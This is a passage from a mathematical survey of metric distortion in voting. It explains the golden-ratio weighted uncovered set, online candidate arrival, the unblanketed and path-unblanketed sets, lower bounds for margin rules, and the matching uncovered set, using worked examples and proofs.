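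Goel and colleagues disproved this with elections of the following kind, here with 31 voters and five candidates.

| Voters | Ranking | Distance to A | Distance to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | D, E, B, C, A | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | E, C, D, A, B | 4 | 0 |
| 11 | A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 2 |
| Social cost | | 112 | 32 |

In one five-candidate election, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, each by 21 to 10. In the other six pairs, the later letter wins by 20 to 11. Ranked Pairs keeps the four larger majorities, discards the other six and elects A, whose social cost is 3.5 times E's. The Schulze rule, which compares two candidates by the strongest chain of majorities leading from each to the other, also elects A. In larger elections of this kind, the ratio for both rules can get arbitrarily close to 5.

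Goel and colleagues therefore conjectured that no margin rule can have a distortion below 5, which would have meant that margins could not improve on the Copeland rule's worst case. Kempe later showed that Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule have an even higher distortion, which grows with the square root of the number of candidates. Munagala and Wang disproved the conjecture in 2019. In the table, A's only route to E is a chain of four majorities, and long chains give weak bounds on cost. Munagala and Wang kept the uncovered set's limit of two steps but changed the vote share that each step requires.

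### Two thresholds

Choose a threshold λ between 1/2 and 1. Candidate A belongs to the λ-weighted uncovered set if at least one of these conditions holds against every other candidate B:

- a share of at least 1 − λ of the voters prefers A to B (the direct condition), or
- for some third candidate C, a share of at least 1 − λ prefers A to C and a share of at least λ prefers C to B (the two-step condition).

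With λ = 1/2 this is the ordinary uncovered set, with ties counting in a candidate's favour. A larger λ makes the direct condition easier to meet, because A needs less support against B. In the two-step condition, A also needs less support against C, but C needs more support against B.

In the 101-voter election, A is uncovered but has 4.85 times the social cost of the optimum B. With λ = 0.6, the weighted uncovered set excludes A, which fails both conditions against B because only one voter prefers A to B and only 50.5% prefer C to B. The set contains B and C, and C's social cost is 2.92 times B's. In the version of this election with three copies of C, the set excludes the only Copeland winner.

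The weighted set can include candidates that the ordinary one excludes. In a 51–49 race between two candidates, the ordinary uncovered set contains only the winner, while the weighted set contains both, because 49% is more than 1 − λ = 40%. A Condorcet winner always belongs to the weighted set, since more than half the voters prefer it to each rival, but it may not be the only member. If every majority is larger than λ, every minority is smaller than 1 − λ, and the two definitions pick the same candidates.

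### Why someone always belongs

Suppose that no candidate belongs to the set. Then every candidate fails both conditions against some other candidate. If we start with any candidate and repeatedly move to one against whom the current candidate fails, we must eventually return to a candidate already visited. This gives a cycle X₁, X₂, …, Xₖ in which each candidate fails both conditions against the next, and Xₖ fails them against X₁.

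Now follow the share of voters who prefer X₁ to each of the others in turn. Fewer than 1 − λ prefer X₁ to X₂, because X₁ fails against X₂. Fewer than 1 − λ prefer Xₖ to X₁, because Xₖ fails against X₁, so more than λ prefer X₁ to Xₖ. The share starts below 1 − λ, which is no larger than λ, and ends above λ. (With k = 2 these are the same share, which is already a contradiction.)

The share of voters who prefer X₁ must cross λ somewhere along the sequence. Let Xⱼ be the first candidate for whom it is above λ, so more than λ of the voters prefer X₁ to Xⱼ. The share for Xⱼ₋₁ is at most λ, so at least 1 − λ of the voters prefer Xⱼ₋₁ to X₁. Then Xⱼ₋₁ meets the two-step condition against Xⱼ, with X₁ as the third candidate, which contradicts the assumption that it does not.

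The proof depends on the two thresholds adding up to one, because if one side of a vote gets a share below λ, the other side must get at least 1 − λ. Raising both thresholds in the two-step condition would give a better bound on cost, but the set could then be empty.

### Where the golden ratio comes from

Both conditions limit A's social cost relative to B's. The direct condition gives a factor of 2/(1 − λ) − 1, by the lemma on vote shares. The two-step formula with p = 1 − λ and q = λ gives the larger of 2/(1 − λ) − 1 and 2/λ + 1. Any member of the set therefore has a social cost of at most

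$$\max\left(\frac{2}{1-\lambda}-1,\ \frac{2}{\lambda}+1\right)$$

times the optimum. The first term rises with λ and the second falls.

| λ | 2/(1 − λ) − 1 | 2/λ + 1 | Guaranteed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.55 | 3.44 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| 0.6 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 0.618 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 0.65 | 4.71 | 4.08 | 4.71 |
| 0.7 | 5.67 | 3.86 | 5.67 |

The best choice makes the two terms equal:

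$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}-\frac{1}{\lambda}=1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \lambda^2+\lambda-1=0 \;\Longrightarrow\; \lambda=\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\approx 0.618.$$

This λ is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and the guaranteed factor is 2 + √5, or about 4.236. For each rival, a candidate needs the support of at least 38.2% of the voters either against that rival or against someone whom at least 61.8% prefer to that rival.

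The golden-ratio set also never contains a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. Suppose all voters prefer X to Y. Y could then be in the set only if there were a candidate C such that at least λ of the voters prefer C to X and at least 1 − λ prefer Y to C. Everyone who prefers C to X also prefers C to Y, so at most 1 − λ of the voters can prefer Y to C. Y could therefore qualify only if exactly λ of the voters preferred C to Y, which is impossible because λ is irrational and a share of voters is always rational.

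Polls work here much as they do for the ordinary uncovered set. If every share in a poll is within five percentage points of the truth, the guaranteed factor rises from 4.24 to about 5.02, compared with 5.44 for the ordinary set with the same error. Most of this increase comes from the 38.2% threshold, where a five-point error matters more. Lowering λ to 0.6 for such a poll reduces the factor to about 4.71.

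### Why no other threshold does better

Munagala and Wang show with two elections on a line that the guarantee is exact. In the election for large λ, B is at 0 and A is at 2, with a share 1 − λ of the voters at 1 and the rest at 0. The voters at 1 are equally far from both candidates and may rank A first, so A meets the direct condition. The average distance is 1 + λ to A and 1 − λ to B, so A's social cost is 2/(1 − λ) − 1 times B's. This ratio is at least 4.236 when λ is at least 0.618.

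For smaller λ, we can put A at −2, B at 0 and C at 2, as in the line election that reached a factor of five, but with a share 1 − λ of the voters at 0 and λ at 1. The voters at 0 are equally far from A and C, so they may rank A ahead of C. Those at 1 are equally far from B and C, so they may rank C ahead of B. A then meets the two-step condition. The average distance is 2 + λ to A and λ to B, so the ratio is 2/λ + 1, which is above 4.236 whenever λ is below 0.618.

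These elections show how bad a member of the set can be, but not that every way of choosing among the members is equally bad. Both elections have a Condorcet winner with less than three times the minimum social cost, and a rule that looked for one first would elect it. Munagala and Wang's rule instead takes the member whose name comes first in the alphabet. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) later proved a bound of 1 + 2√2, or about 3.83, for margin rules with more general comparisons.

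### Worst-off and median voters

The lower distortion does not come with a lower fairness ratio. Munagala and Wang use these distances, which obey the triangle inequality.

| Share of voters | Ranking | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | C, B, A | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − λ | B, A, C | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A share 1 − λ of voters prefers A to C and a share λ prefers C to B, so A belongs to the set whatever λ is. Everyone is one unit from B, but the worst-off voters are five units from A, so the fairness ratio is at least 5. With λ = 0.618, these voters make up 61.8% of the electorate. The average distance to A is 3 + 2λ, or 4.236 for this λ, so the same election also attains the bound on social cost. The general link between distortion and fairness implies that the fairness ratio of the golden-ratio set is at most about 6.24.

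Changing the thresholds makes the guarantee much worse for the median voter. Suppose 60% of the voters are at B and 40% are halfway between B and A. A belongs to the golden-ratio set, because 40% is more than 38.2%. The median cost of B is zero and that of A is the full distance between them, so the ratio is unbounded. The ordinary uncovered set guarantees a factor of five for the median. The weighted set guarantees this only from about the 62nd percentile up, where so many voters are close to the optimum that any group of 38.2% must include some of them. The ordinary set is therefore the better choice for a group that cares mainly about its median member.

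### Candidates who arrive one at a time

When voters compare only the incumbent with each new challenger, the cost ratio that a deterministic rule can guarantee grows with the square root of the number of rounds. This growth stops if voters also rank everyone who has appeared so far, even though only the incumbent or the newcomer can win. Fujii and colleagues and Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026, *Distortion in Online Voting*) proved this independently in papers from November 2026. Ghasemi and colleagues describe a hiring committee that interviews applicants one by one. After each interview, it must keep its current choice or switch to the new applicant, and it can't go back to anyone it has turned down.

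In both papers, the incumbent stays as long as it belongs to the golden-ratio set of all the candidates so far, and otherwise the newcomer replaces it. The winner therefore has at most 4.236 times the minimum social cost, provided that the newcomer belongs to the set whenever the incumbent drops out of it.

Let W be the incumbent and Z the newcomer, and suppose W belonged to the set before Z arrived but no longer does. The votes among the earlier candidates have not changed, so W must be failing against Z. Z then meets one of the two conditions against each of the others:

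- **Against W.** Fewer than 1 − λ of the voters prefer W to Z, so more than λ prefer Z to W.
- **Against any X whom at least 1 − λ rank below W.** If λ or more preferred X to Z, W would meet the two-step condition against Z through X. Fewer than λ do, so more than 1 − λ prefer Z to X.
- **Against any other Y.** W met the two-step condition against Y through some X, with at least 1 − λ preferring W to X and at least λ preferring X to Y. More than 1 − λ prefer Z to X, as just shown, so Z meets the condition against Y through the same X.

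The argument works for every λ from 1/2 to 1. It also gives a second proof that the set is never empty, since a single candidate always belongs to it. When all the candidates are known from the start, one can find a member by applying the rule to them in any order. Each new candidate requires only one pass through the earlier ones, so the whole process takes about m² steps once the vote shares are available.

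In the election with ballots ABCD, DABC and BCDA, round-by-round majority voting in the order B, A, D, C chose C, whom every voter ranks below B. Under the new rule, A replaces B, because only a third of the voters prefer B to A. D comes next and beats A by two to one, but A stays, because two thirds prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to D. A then beats C and wins. Applying the rule required the vote between D and B, although B had already been eliminated. A legislature that wanted this guarantee would have to ask its members how each new bill compares with the ones they have already rejected.

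### What it costs not to go back

If the group could return to earlier candidates, full rankings would allow a factor of 3 in every round. Ghasemi and colleagues use an example with three candidates to show that a group that can't go back has to accept a larger factor. Ten voters prefer A to B and ten prefer B to A. Suppose the rule keeps B (if it keeps A, swap the names), and then C arrives.

| Voters | Ranking | Distances to A, B, C if B wins | Distances to A, B, C if C wins |
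|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, C, B | 1, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 2 |
| 3 | B, A, C | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 7 | C, B, A | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Social cost | | 27, 47, 13 | 10, 30, 36 |

Both sets of distances fit the ballots. If the rule stays with B, C may have been the best choice, giving a ratio of 47/13 (about 3.62). If it switches to C, the rejected A may have been the best, giving a ratio of 3.6. Adjusting the sizes of the groups raises the smaller ratio towards √13 (about 3.606). This limit is exact for three candidates, since Ghasemi and colleagues also give a rule that achieves it.

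For longer sequences, Fujii and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 2 + √5, so the golden-ratio rule is the best possible. Their proof uses electorates like the one below, which has seven candidates numbered in order of arrival.

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 38.2% | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 20.6% | 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, 7 |
| 20.6% | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, 7, 6 |
| 20.6% | 1, 4, 3, 2, 7, 6, 5 |

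In each pair of consecutive candidates, only one of the three smaller groups prefers the earlier one, so the later one wins with 79.4% of the vote. Yet 61.8% of the voters prefer candidate 1 to candidate 7. With L smaller groups and L(L − 1) + 1 candidates, the later candidate's majority in each pair approaches 100% as L grows, while 61.8% of the voters still prefer the first candidate to the last.

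A deterministic rule must either reject some newcomer or accept them all. If it rejects one, the 38.2% may be at that newcomer's position, two units from the incumbent, while almost all the others are one unit from the newcomer and three from the incumbent. These distances match those to B and A in the election with voters at 0 and 1, and the ratio approaches 2/0.618 + 1, or 4.236. If the rule accepts every newcomer, the 38.2% may be midway between the first candidate and the last, with almost everyone else at the first. This is the election with voters at the midpoint, and the ratio approaches 2/0.382 − 1, which is also 4.236.

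The construction comes close to this figure only with very long sequences. With 100 smaller groups and 9,901 candidates, it rules out only guarantees below about 4.17. Fujii and colleagues say they used versions of ChatGPT to derive some of the paper's bounds, mainly the lower ones, and then checked and rewrote the proofs themselves.

With a randomized rule, the factor does not grow with the number of rounds T when voters compare only the incumbent and the challenger. When all rankings are known and the list of candidates is fixed in advance, randomization lowers the factor to 3. It is not known whether a randomized rule also does better than a deterministic one when the list depends on who has won so far. The table gives the best factor any rule can guarantee over T rounds.

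| Information about voters | Deterministic rule | Random rule, list fixed in advance | Random rule, list may depend on past winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent against challenger only | of order √T | 3 | 5 |
| Rankings of everyone so far | 4.24 | 3 | between 3 and 4.24 |

Following one randomly drawn voter throughout achieves the factors of 3 and 5. With full rankings and a list that reacts to past winners, its factor is still 5, because that voter can gradually be identified from the winners, and the next candidate can then be chosen to suit everyone else. The deterministic golden-ratio rule has a smaller factor in this case. Fujii and colleagues conjecture that the best random rule here has a factor strictly between 3 and 2 + √5.

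## Comparisons through several candidates: the unblanketed set

The golden-ratio set guarantees a factor of 2 + √5, or about 4.24, while full rankings allow a factor of 3. The best factor that a deterministic margin rule can guarantee is unknown, but the best known bounds, from Lin and Wang, put it between 3.1828 and 3.8284. Progress since the golden-ratio set has come from a simpler description of the worst-case distances for a winner.

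### The worst distances for given ballots

Suppose a rule elects A and the optimum is B. Write x(C) for the distance between candidate C and B, so that x(B) = 0. If a voter v ranks C above D, then

$$x(C) \le d(v,B)+d(v,C) \le d(v,B)+d(v,D) \le 2\,d(v,B)+x(D),$$

so v is at least half of x(C) − x(D) away from B. The ballots also limit how far v can be from C, because d(v, C) ≤ d(v, D) ≤ d(v, B) + x(D) for every D that v ranks below C. A biased metric is one in which every voter is as close to B, and then as far from the other candidates, as these limits allow:

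$$d(v,B)=\tfrac12\max_{C \text{ above } D}\bigl(x(C)-x(D)\bigr),\qquad d(v,C)-d(v,B)=\min_{D \text{ not above } C} x(D).$$

The maximum counts as zero if it would be negative, and the minimum includes C itself.

Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan introduced these metrics in *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (2021). They proved that the formulas give valid distances, and that replacing any metric with the biased metric that has the same values of x never raises B's cost and never lowers another candidate's extra cost. Some biased metric therefore gives the worst ratio for any ballots and any winner, and the adversary has to choose only one number for each candidate.

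The distances given earlier for the three-voter cycle are already of this kind, with C as the optimum and A and B two units from it. In the 101-voter election, the biased metric puts the one voter who is off the line 1 unit from every candidate instead of 2. This raises the ratio between the costs of A and B from 252/52 (4.85) to 251/51 (4.92).

### A condition on vote shares

Voter v's extra cost from A rather than B is d(v, A) − d(v, B). If these extra costs add up to at most λ times the sum of 2d(v, B) over all voters, then A costs at most 1 + 2λ times as much as B.

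To compare the totals, choose a distance t and call a candidate near if it is within t of B, and far otherwise. A voter's first bar is longer than t only if they rank every near candidate above A. Their second bar is longer than t if they rank some far candidate above B. A's cost is therefore at most 1 + 2λ times B's if, for every division of the candidates into a near group containing B and a far group containing A, the share of voters who rank the whole near group above A is at most λ times the share who rank someone in the far group above B. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, also give a version of this condition that a candidate meets if and only if the cost bound holds.

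Margins don't contain these shares, but they do limit them. Write w(X, Y) for the share of voters who prefer X to Y. The first share is at most the smallest w(C, A) for a near candidate C, and the second is at least the largest w(D, B) for a far candidate D. So it is enough that, for every division,

$$\min_{C\ \text{near}} w(C,A)\ \le\ \lambda \max_{D\ \text{far}} w(D,B).$$

Suppose 35% of the voters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to L, and L and B tie. If L is far, the condition is 65% ≤ λ · 50%. If L is near, it is 40% ≤ λ · 35%. Both hold with λ = 1.3, so A's social cost is at most 3.6 times B's. The one-step lemma gives a weaker bound of 4.71, and the two-step formula through L gives 5.

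In the three-voter cycle the condition holds with λ = 1, so no ratio there exceeds 3. Munagala and Wang proved the same for any election whose candidates can be arranged in a circle so that the margins are the same from every position. An election that is hard for margin rules must therefore lack this symmetry.

### A proxy for the rival

The condition can also give a bound that is far too high. In the 101-voter election, only one voter prefers A to B. With C in the near group, the condition is 50/101 ≤ λ · 1/101, which gives a factor of 101, although A's social cost is at most five times B's.

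Charikar and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, fix this by letting another candidate K stand in for B. K can be B itself or any other candidate except A with w(B, A) ≤ λ · w(K, B). The condition then only has to hold for divisions that put both B and K in the near group, and a far candidate's support against K now counts as well:

$$\min_{C\ \text{near}} w(C,A)\ \le\ \lambda \max_{D\ \text{far}} \max\{w(D,B),\,w(D,K)\}.$$

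To see why this is enough, we line up all the second bars so that they start at zero. Voters who prefer K to B have second bars at least x(K) long. We slide the second bars of all the other voters to the right by x(K), which doesn't change the total length. At every point between 0 and x(K), at least a share w(K, B) of the second bars and at most a share w(B, A) of the first bars are present, so the requirement on K covers this stretch. Beyond x(K), a voter's second bar now reaches at least to x(D) for every far candidate D whom the voter ranks above B or above K, so the displayed condition covers the rest.

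In the 101-voter election, C can be the proxy. The requirement on C is 100/101 ≤ λ · 51/101, and the only remaining division gives 50/101 ≤ λ · 51/101. So λ = 100/51 is enough, and the factor is 251/51, which equals the ratio in the biased metric.

The proxy also gives a short proof that Ranked Pairs has a distortion of at most 3 with four candidates. If the Ranked Pairs winner A loses to B, a chain of majorities leads from A to B, and each majority is at least as large as w(B, A). With four candidates, the longest such chain is A, C, K, B. We take K as the proxy and set λ = 1. If C is near, w(C, A) ≤ w(A, B), because w(A, C) ≥ w(B, A). If C is far, w(B, A) ≤ w(C, K).

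With five candidates the chain can be longer, but the argument doesn't extend to several proxies in a row, because a single voter's bar might have to cover two separate stretches at once. If it did extend, Ranked Pairs would have a distortion of at most 3 in every election, which the counterexample by Goel and colleagues rules out.

### The unblanketed set

Charikar and colleagues turn the condition into a rule with two thresholds, α ≥ β > 1/2. A candidate A is unblanketed if, for every rival B, there is a candidate K, either B itself or someone whom at least a share α prefers to B, such that one of these holds:

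- **Directly.** At most a share β of the voters prefers K to A.
- **Through L.** At most a share α prefers K to A, and there is another candidate L such that at least a share β prefers A to L and at most a share β prefers K to L.

Otherwise B blankets A. When α = β, the second option adds nothing, and the unblanketed set is the weighted uncovered set with that threshold.

The thresholds come from the proxy condition. K's support against B is large enough if 1 ≤ λα. On the route through L, a division with L near requires 1 − β ≤ λ(1 − α), since at most 1 − β prefer L to A and at least 1 − α prefer A to K. A division with L far requires α ≤ λ(1 − β). When all three are equalities, α = 1/λ, 1 − β = 1/λ² and 1 − α = 1/λ³, so

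$$\frac1\lambda+\frac1{\lambda^3}=1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda^3=\lambda^2+1.$$

The solution is λ ≈ 1.466, with α ≈ 68.2% and β ≈ 53.4%. The direct route requires β ≤ λ(1 − β), which holds comfortably. The distortion is at most 1 + 2λ, which is below 3.9312. In a 60–40 race between two candidates, the golden-ratio set includes the loser, but the unblanketed set does not.

To prove that someone is always unblanketed, suppose that every candidate is blanketed by another. As with the weighted uncovered set, this gives a cycle in which each candidate blankets the next. Choose any K on the cycle and move forward to the first candidate A with w(K, A) < α. One exists because the candidate just before K blankets K and so beats it. The candidate B just before A is either K or loses to K by at least α, so K is a valid proxy for B. Because B blankets A, the direct route must fail, and w(K, A) lies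 between β and α.

If we draw an arrow from each K to the A found this way, the arrows contain a second cycle. Let L be any candidate on this cycle, and let A′ be the first candidate after L with w(A′, L) > β. The candidate K′ just before A′ is not L, because L beats the candidate right after it. We also have w(K′, L) ≤ β, since K′ comes before A′. So A′ passes the test against K′ through L, which contradicts the assumption that K′ blankets A′.

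### Paths of any length

The unblanketed set allows one intermediate candidate L between A and the proxy. Lin and Wang allow any number. For a pair (A, K), they draw an arrow from X to Y whenever

$$w(Y,A) \le \lambda\, w(X,K).$$

An arrow from X to Y compares the support for Y against A with the support for X against K, so it is not a majority vote. A is path-unblanketed if, for every rival B, there is a valid proxy K that A can reach along these arrows. In the example with 35% support for A against B, B is its own proxy and λ = 1.3. The arrow from A to L exists because 40% ≤ 1.3 · 35%, and the arrow from L to B exists because 65% ≤ 1.3 · 50%.

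The length of the path doesn't affect the bound on cost. Every division of the candidates puts A in the far group and K in the near group, so the path must at some point step from a far candidate X to a near candidate Y. That one arrow gives

$$\min_{C\ \text{near}} w(C,A)\ \le\ w(Y,A)\ \le\ \lambda\, w(X,K)\ \le\ \lambda\max_{D\ \text{far}} w(D,K),$$

which is the proxy condition. Different divisions may use different arrows, but each needs only one, so the factor is 1 + 2λ for a path of two arrows or twenty, unlike the bound due to Kempe for chains of majorities.

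A smaller λ gives a better bound but fewer arrows, and if λ is too small, there might be no path-unblanketed candidate. Lin and Wang prove that one always exists when λ = √2. If there were none, the same two-cycle construction would give a cycle of candidates, numbered in order, in which each t is a proxy that t + 1 cannot reach. Between 58.6% and 70.7% of the voters would prefer t to t + 1. Let R(t) be the members of this cycle that t + 1 can reach in the graph for the pair (t + 1, t). They show that one of three patterns must appear among these sets, and that each pattern is impossible.

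In the simplest pattern, s is in R(t) and t is in R(s). Since t + 1 can reach s but not t, there is no arrow from s to t, which means that w(t, t + 1) > λ · w(s, t). The left side is below 1/λ, so w(s, t) < 1/λ², which is 1/2 when λ = √2. Swapping s and t gives w(t, s) < 1/2 as well, which is impossible because the two shares must add up to 1. Another pattern requires the two shares of one vote to add up to more than λ² − 1 = 1, which is also impossible. Both contradictions disappear for any smaller λ, so a better bound needs another argument.

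The rule therefore has a distortion of at most 1 + 2√2, or about 3.828, and a computer can find a winner in time polynomial in the number of candidates. The bound is exact for this rule. In a two-candidate election where just over 41.4% prefer A to B, both candidates are path-unblanketed, and the rule may break the tie in favour of A. With the voters placed as in the midpoint example for the one-step lemma, A's cost is close to 3.828 times B's. As with the golden-ratio set, a better way of choosing among the members might lower the bound.

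For five or six candidates, Lin and Wang prove that λ can be as low as 1.1673, which gives a factor of 3.3346. A counterexample would have to fit one of a finite number of patterns of inequalities between vote shares. For a cycle of three there are at most 216 patterns, but for a cycle of six the bound is about 6 × 10³⁶. The program therefore builds the patterns one choice at a time and drops a branch as soon as its inequalities contradict each other, checking each contradiction in exact arithmetic.

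### Why margins cannot reach 3

A deterministic margin rule picks the same winner for every set of ballots with the same margins. A lower bound therefore needs one set of margins and, for each possible winner, ballots with those margins and distances that give that winner a high social cost. Charikar and colleagues found such margins for five candidates. Candidate 5 beats 1 with 60.7% of the votes, 1 beats 2 with 64.1%, 2 beats 3 with 67.7%, 3 beats 4 with 71.6%, and 4 beats 5 with 75.6%. Each majority after the first is about 1.056 times the one before.

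Suppose the rule elects 2. The same margins can come from ballots in which the 39.3% of voters who prefer 1 to 5 all rank 1 first. Put these voters at 1, the other voters one unit from 1, and all other candidates two units from 1. The average distance to 1 is then 0.607. The 64.1% who prefer 1 to 2 are two units farther from 2 than from 1, and the rest are equally far from both. The cost ratio is 1 + 2 × 0.641/0.607, or about 3.113. If the rule elects 3, 4 or 5, the same construction works with the preceding candidate as the optimum, because each majority is larger than the one before it by the same factor.

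It fails if the rule elects 1, since the majority for 5 over 1 is the smallest in the cycle. In that case, Charikar and colleagues use other ballots with the same margins, and place 1 and 2 four units from 5, and 3 and 4 two units from 5.

| Share of voters | Ranking | Distance to 5 | Distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.9% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.4% | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.9% | 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 1 | 5 |
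| 28.4% | 4, 5, 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 24.4% | 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | | 1.149 | 3.577 |

The ratio is again about 3.113, so no deterministic margin rule can guarantee less than 3.1128. A rule that uses full rankings could tell these elections apart and elect a different candidate in each, with a factor of at most 3, whereas a margin rule must elect the same candidate in all of them. Randomized margin rules can reach an expected factor of 3, so the extra loss comes from having to choose a single winner using only the margins.

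The majorities can't grow much faster than this. A voter can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a three-way cycle, so the three shares can't add up to more than 200%. Here 4 beats 2 with 60.7%, 2 beats 3 with 67.7% and 3 beats 4 with 71.6%, which add up to 200%. Charikar and colleagues expected this kind of restriction to make larger cycles less useful.

Lin and Wang nevertheless raised the lower bound to 3.1828 with 17 candidates, by making much more use of half distances like those of 3 and 4 in the table. For each of the 17 possible winners, they give weighted rankings that produce the same 136 margins, with 1,810 rankings in all. They found the rankings with a linear program and confirmed the result with exact arithmetic. They used GPT-based tools from OpenAI for much of the work of designing the search and writing the code that checks it. The bound also holds for more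 than 17 candidates, because one can add a copy of an existing candidate next to the original on every ballot.

| Candidates | No deterministic margin rule guarantees less than | Some deterministic margin rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 or 6 | 3.11 | 3.34 |
| 7 to 16 | 3.11 | 3.83 |
| 17 or more | 3.18 | 3.83 |

The upper bounds can probably be improved. Lin and Wang's existence proof uses only the fact that the two shares in each vote add up to one. It does not use the further restrictions on margins that come from real rankings, such as the limit on three-way cycles.

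### Votes on larger groups

Charikar and colleagues also consider rules that are given voters' rankings of every group of k candidates, but not which voters gave them. With k = 2 these are margin rules, and when k equals the number of candidates they use the full rankings. Some AI developers already collect this kind of data to train language models on human preferences, by asking people to rank four to nine responses at a time.

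Familiar rules are of little help here, since even plurality can't be computed from groups of a fixed size when there are more candidates than that. Charikar and colleagues therefore designed a new deterministic rule, Simultaneous Lottery Veto, which has three stages:

1. **Shortlist.** The rule draws an arrow from X to Y if at least a share θ of the voters prefers X to Y. It keeps a group of candidates with no arrows between them, from which every other candidate is at most two arrows away. Every directed graph has such a group. Some candidate on the shortlist costs at most 4/θ − 3 times as much as the optimum.
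2. **Scores.** Each remaining candidate starts with a score equal to its probability in a stable lottery. If we draw k − 1 candidates from this lottery and compare them with any single challenger, a random voter likes the challenger best with probability at most 1/k.
3. **Elimination.** The rule computes a second stable lottery from the ballots turned upside down, which favours unpopular candidates. It lowers the scores at rates equal to these probabilities and recomputes the lottery whenever a score reaches zero. The last candidate with a positive score wins.

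The proof depends on a limit on how much probability a stable lottery can give to a group that many voters rank below a single candidate. If a share s of voters prefers B to everyone in the far group, the lottery gives that group probability at most 1 − s + g, where g is an error of order √(log k / k). Let A be the winner and p the near group's starting score. If a share r of voters ranks the whole near group above A, the same limit, applied to the reversed ballots, implies that the near group's score falls at a rate of at most 1 − r + g. The score reaches zero within one unit of time, so p ≤ 1 − r + g. The far group's starting score is 1 − p, which is at most 1 − s + g by the first bound, so r ≤ (1 − p) + g ≤ (1 − s) + 2g.

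Apart from the error 2g, this is the near-and-far condition on vote shares with λ = 1, which gives a factor of 3. The error is small relative to 1 − s because no candidate on the shortlist beats another by θ or more, so 1 − s is at least 1 − θ. As k grows, θ can approach 1, and the distortion exceeds 3 by an amount of order (log k / k)^(1/4).

This result concerns the limit of large k, and with the constants in the proof, the guarantee falls below 3.83 only when k is in the millions. For groups of a realistic size, the path-unblanketed set therefore still has the better proven bound, although it uses only pairs. It is not known how much a deterministic rule can gain from groups of three or four. With randomization, the gain is already large at three, where *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best expected factor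 is 7/3. The deterministic rule has the practical advantage of needing only each voter's favourite and least favourite in a group, which people can name without ranking everyone in between.

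## Using full rankings: the matching uncovered set

A deterministic rule that uses only margins cannot guarantee a factor below 3.18. In the paper that introduced the golden-ratio set, Munagala and Wang also proposed the matching uncovered set, which uses the full rankings. If a candidate A in the ordinary uncovered set loses to B, there must be a single candidate C such that a majority prefers A to C and a majority prefers C to B. In the matching uncovered set, C can differ from one pair of voters to the next.

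### Pairing voters with voters

For two candidates A and B, the graph G(A, B) contains every voter twice, once on the left and once on the right. Voter v on the left is linked to voter v′ on the right if there is a candidate C, possibly A or B itself, such that v likes C at least as much as B and v′ likes A at least as much as C. A perfect matching is a set of links that includes each voter on the left and each voter on the right exactly once. A belongs to the matching uncovered set if G(A, B) has a perfect matching for every rival B.

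If at least half the voters prefer A to B, a perfect matching exists. A voter who prefers A to B is linked to everyone on the opposite side, through A if the voter is on the left and through B if on the right. So we can pair each left voter who prefers B with a different right voter who prefers A, and pair the rest in any way. This means a Condorcet winner always belongs to the set.

In the three-voter cycle, A beats B but loses to C by two to one, so only G(A, C) needs checking.

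| Voter | Ranking | At least as good as C (left) | At least as bad as A (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B, C | A |
| 3 | C, A, B | C | A, B |

Voter 3 on the left is linked only to voter 1 on the right, through C. That leaves voter 2 on the left with voter 3 on the right, through B, and voter 1 on the left with voter 2 on the right, through A. These three pairs form a perfect matching, so A belongs to the set, and by symmetry so do B and C.

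The matching uncovered set excludes A in the 101-voter election, where A is uncovered but has 4.85 times the social cost of B. Fifty voters rank the candidates B, A, C. On the left side of G(A, B), these voters can link only through B, and only one voter on the right ranks B below A. All fifty would need that voter as their partner, so no perfect matching exists.

### Why a perfect matching gives a factor of 3

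Suppose a perfect matching in G(A, B) pairs v on the left with v′ on the right through candidate C. Write D for the distance between B and C. Voter v′ likes A at least as much as C, so

$$d(v',A)\le d(v',C)\le d(v',B)+D.$$

Voter v likes C at least as much as B, so

$$D\le d(v,B)+d(v,C)\le 2\,d(v,B).$$

The distance D therefore cancels, which leaves

$$d(v',A)-d(v',B)\le 2\,d(v,B).$$

Different pairs may use different candidates C, but D cancels within each pair. Every voter appears once on each side, so summing over all pairs gives SC(A) − SC(B) ≤ 2·SC(B). A's social cost is therefore at most three times B's.

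With the distances given at the start for the three-voter cycle, all these inequalities are equalities, so the ratio is exactly 3. Voters 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 2 and 2 farther from A than from C, and their partners on the left are at distances 0, 1 and 1 from C.

Kempe independently found the same condition through the transport problem in which voters turn tokens marked A into tokens marked B. Voter v′ changes the mark on a token from A to C and hands the token to v, who changes the mark to B. Each voter hands over at most one token, receives at most one and marks at most one with B, so each voter's total cost is at most three.

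Every member A of the set also has a fairness ratio of at most 3, because the k voters farthest from A have k different partners. The bound for the ordinary uncovered set is 5.

### Why existence was only a conjecture

A factor of 3 is the lowest that any deterministic rule can guarantee, but in 2019 nobody knew whether the matching uncovered set always had a member. A rule could already use linear programming to find each candidate's worst cost ratio for given ballots and elect the candidate with the lowest ratio. Results on the golden-ratio set implied that this rule has a distortion of at most 4.24, but nobody knew whether its distortion was 3.

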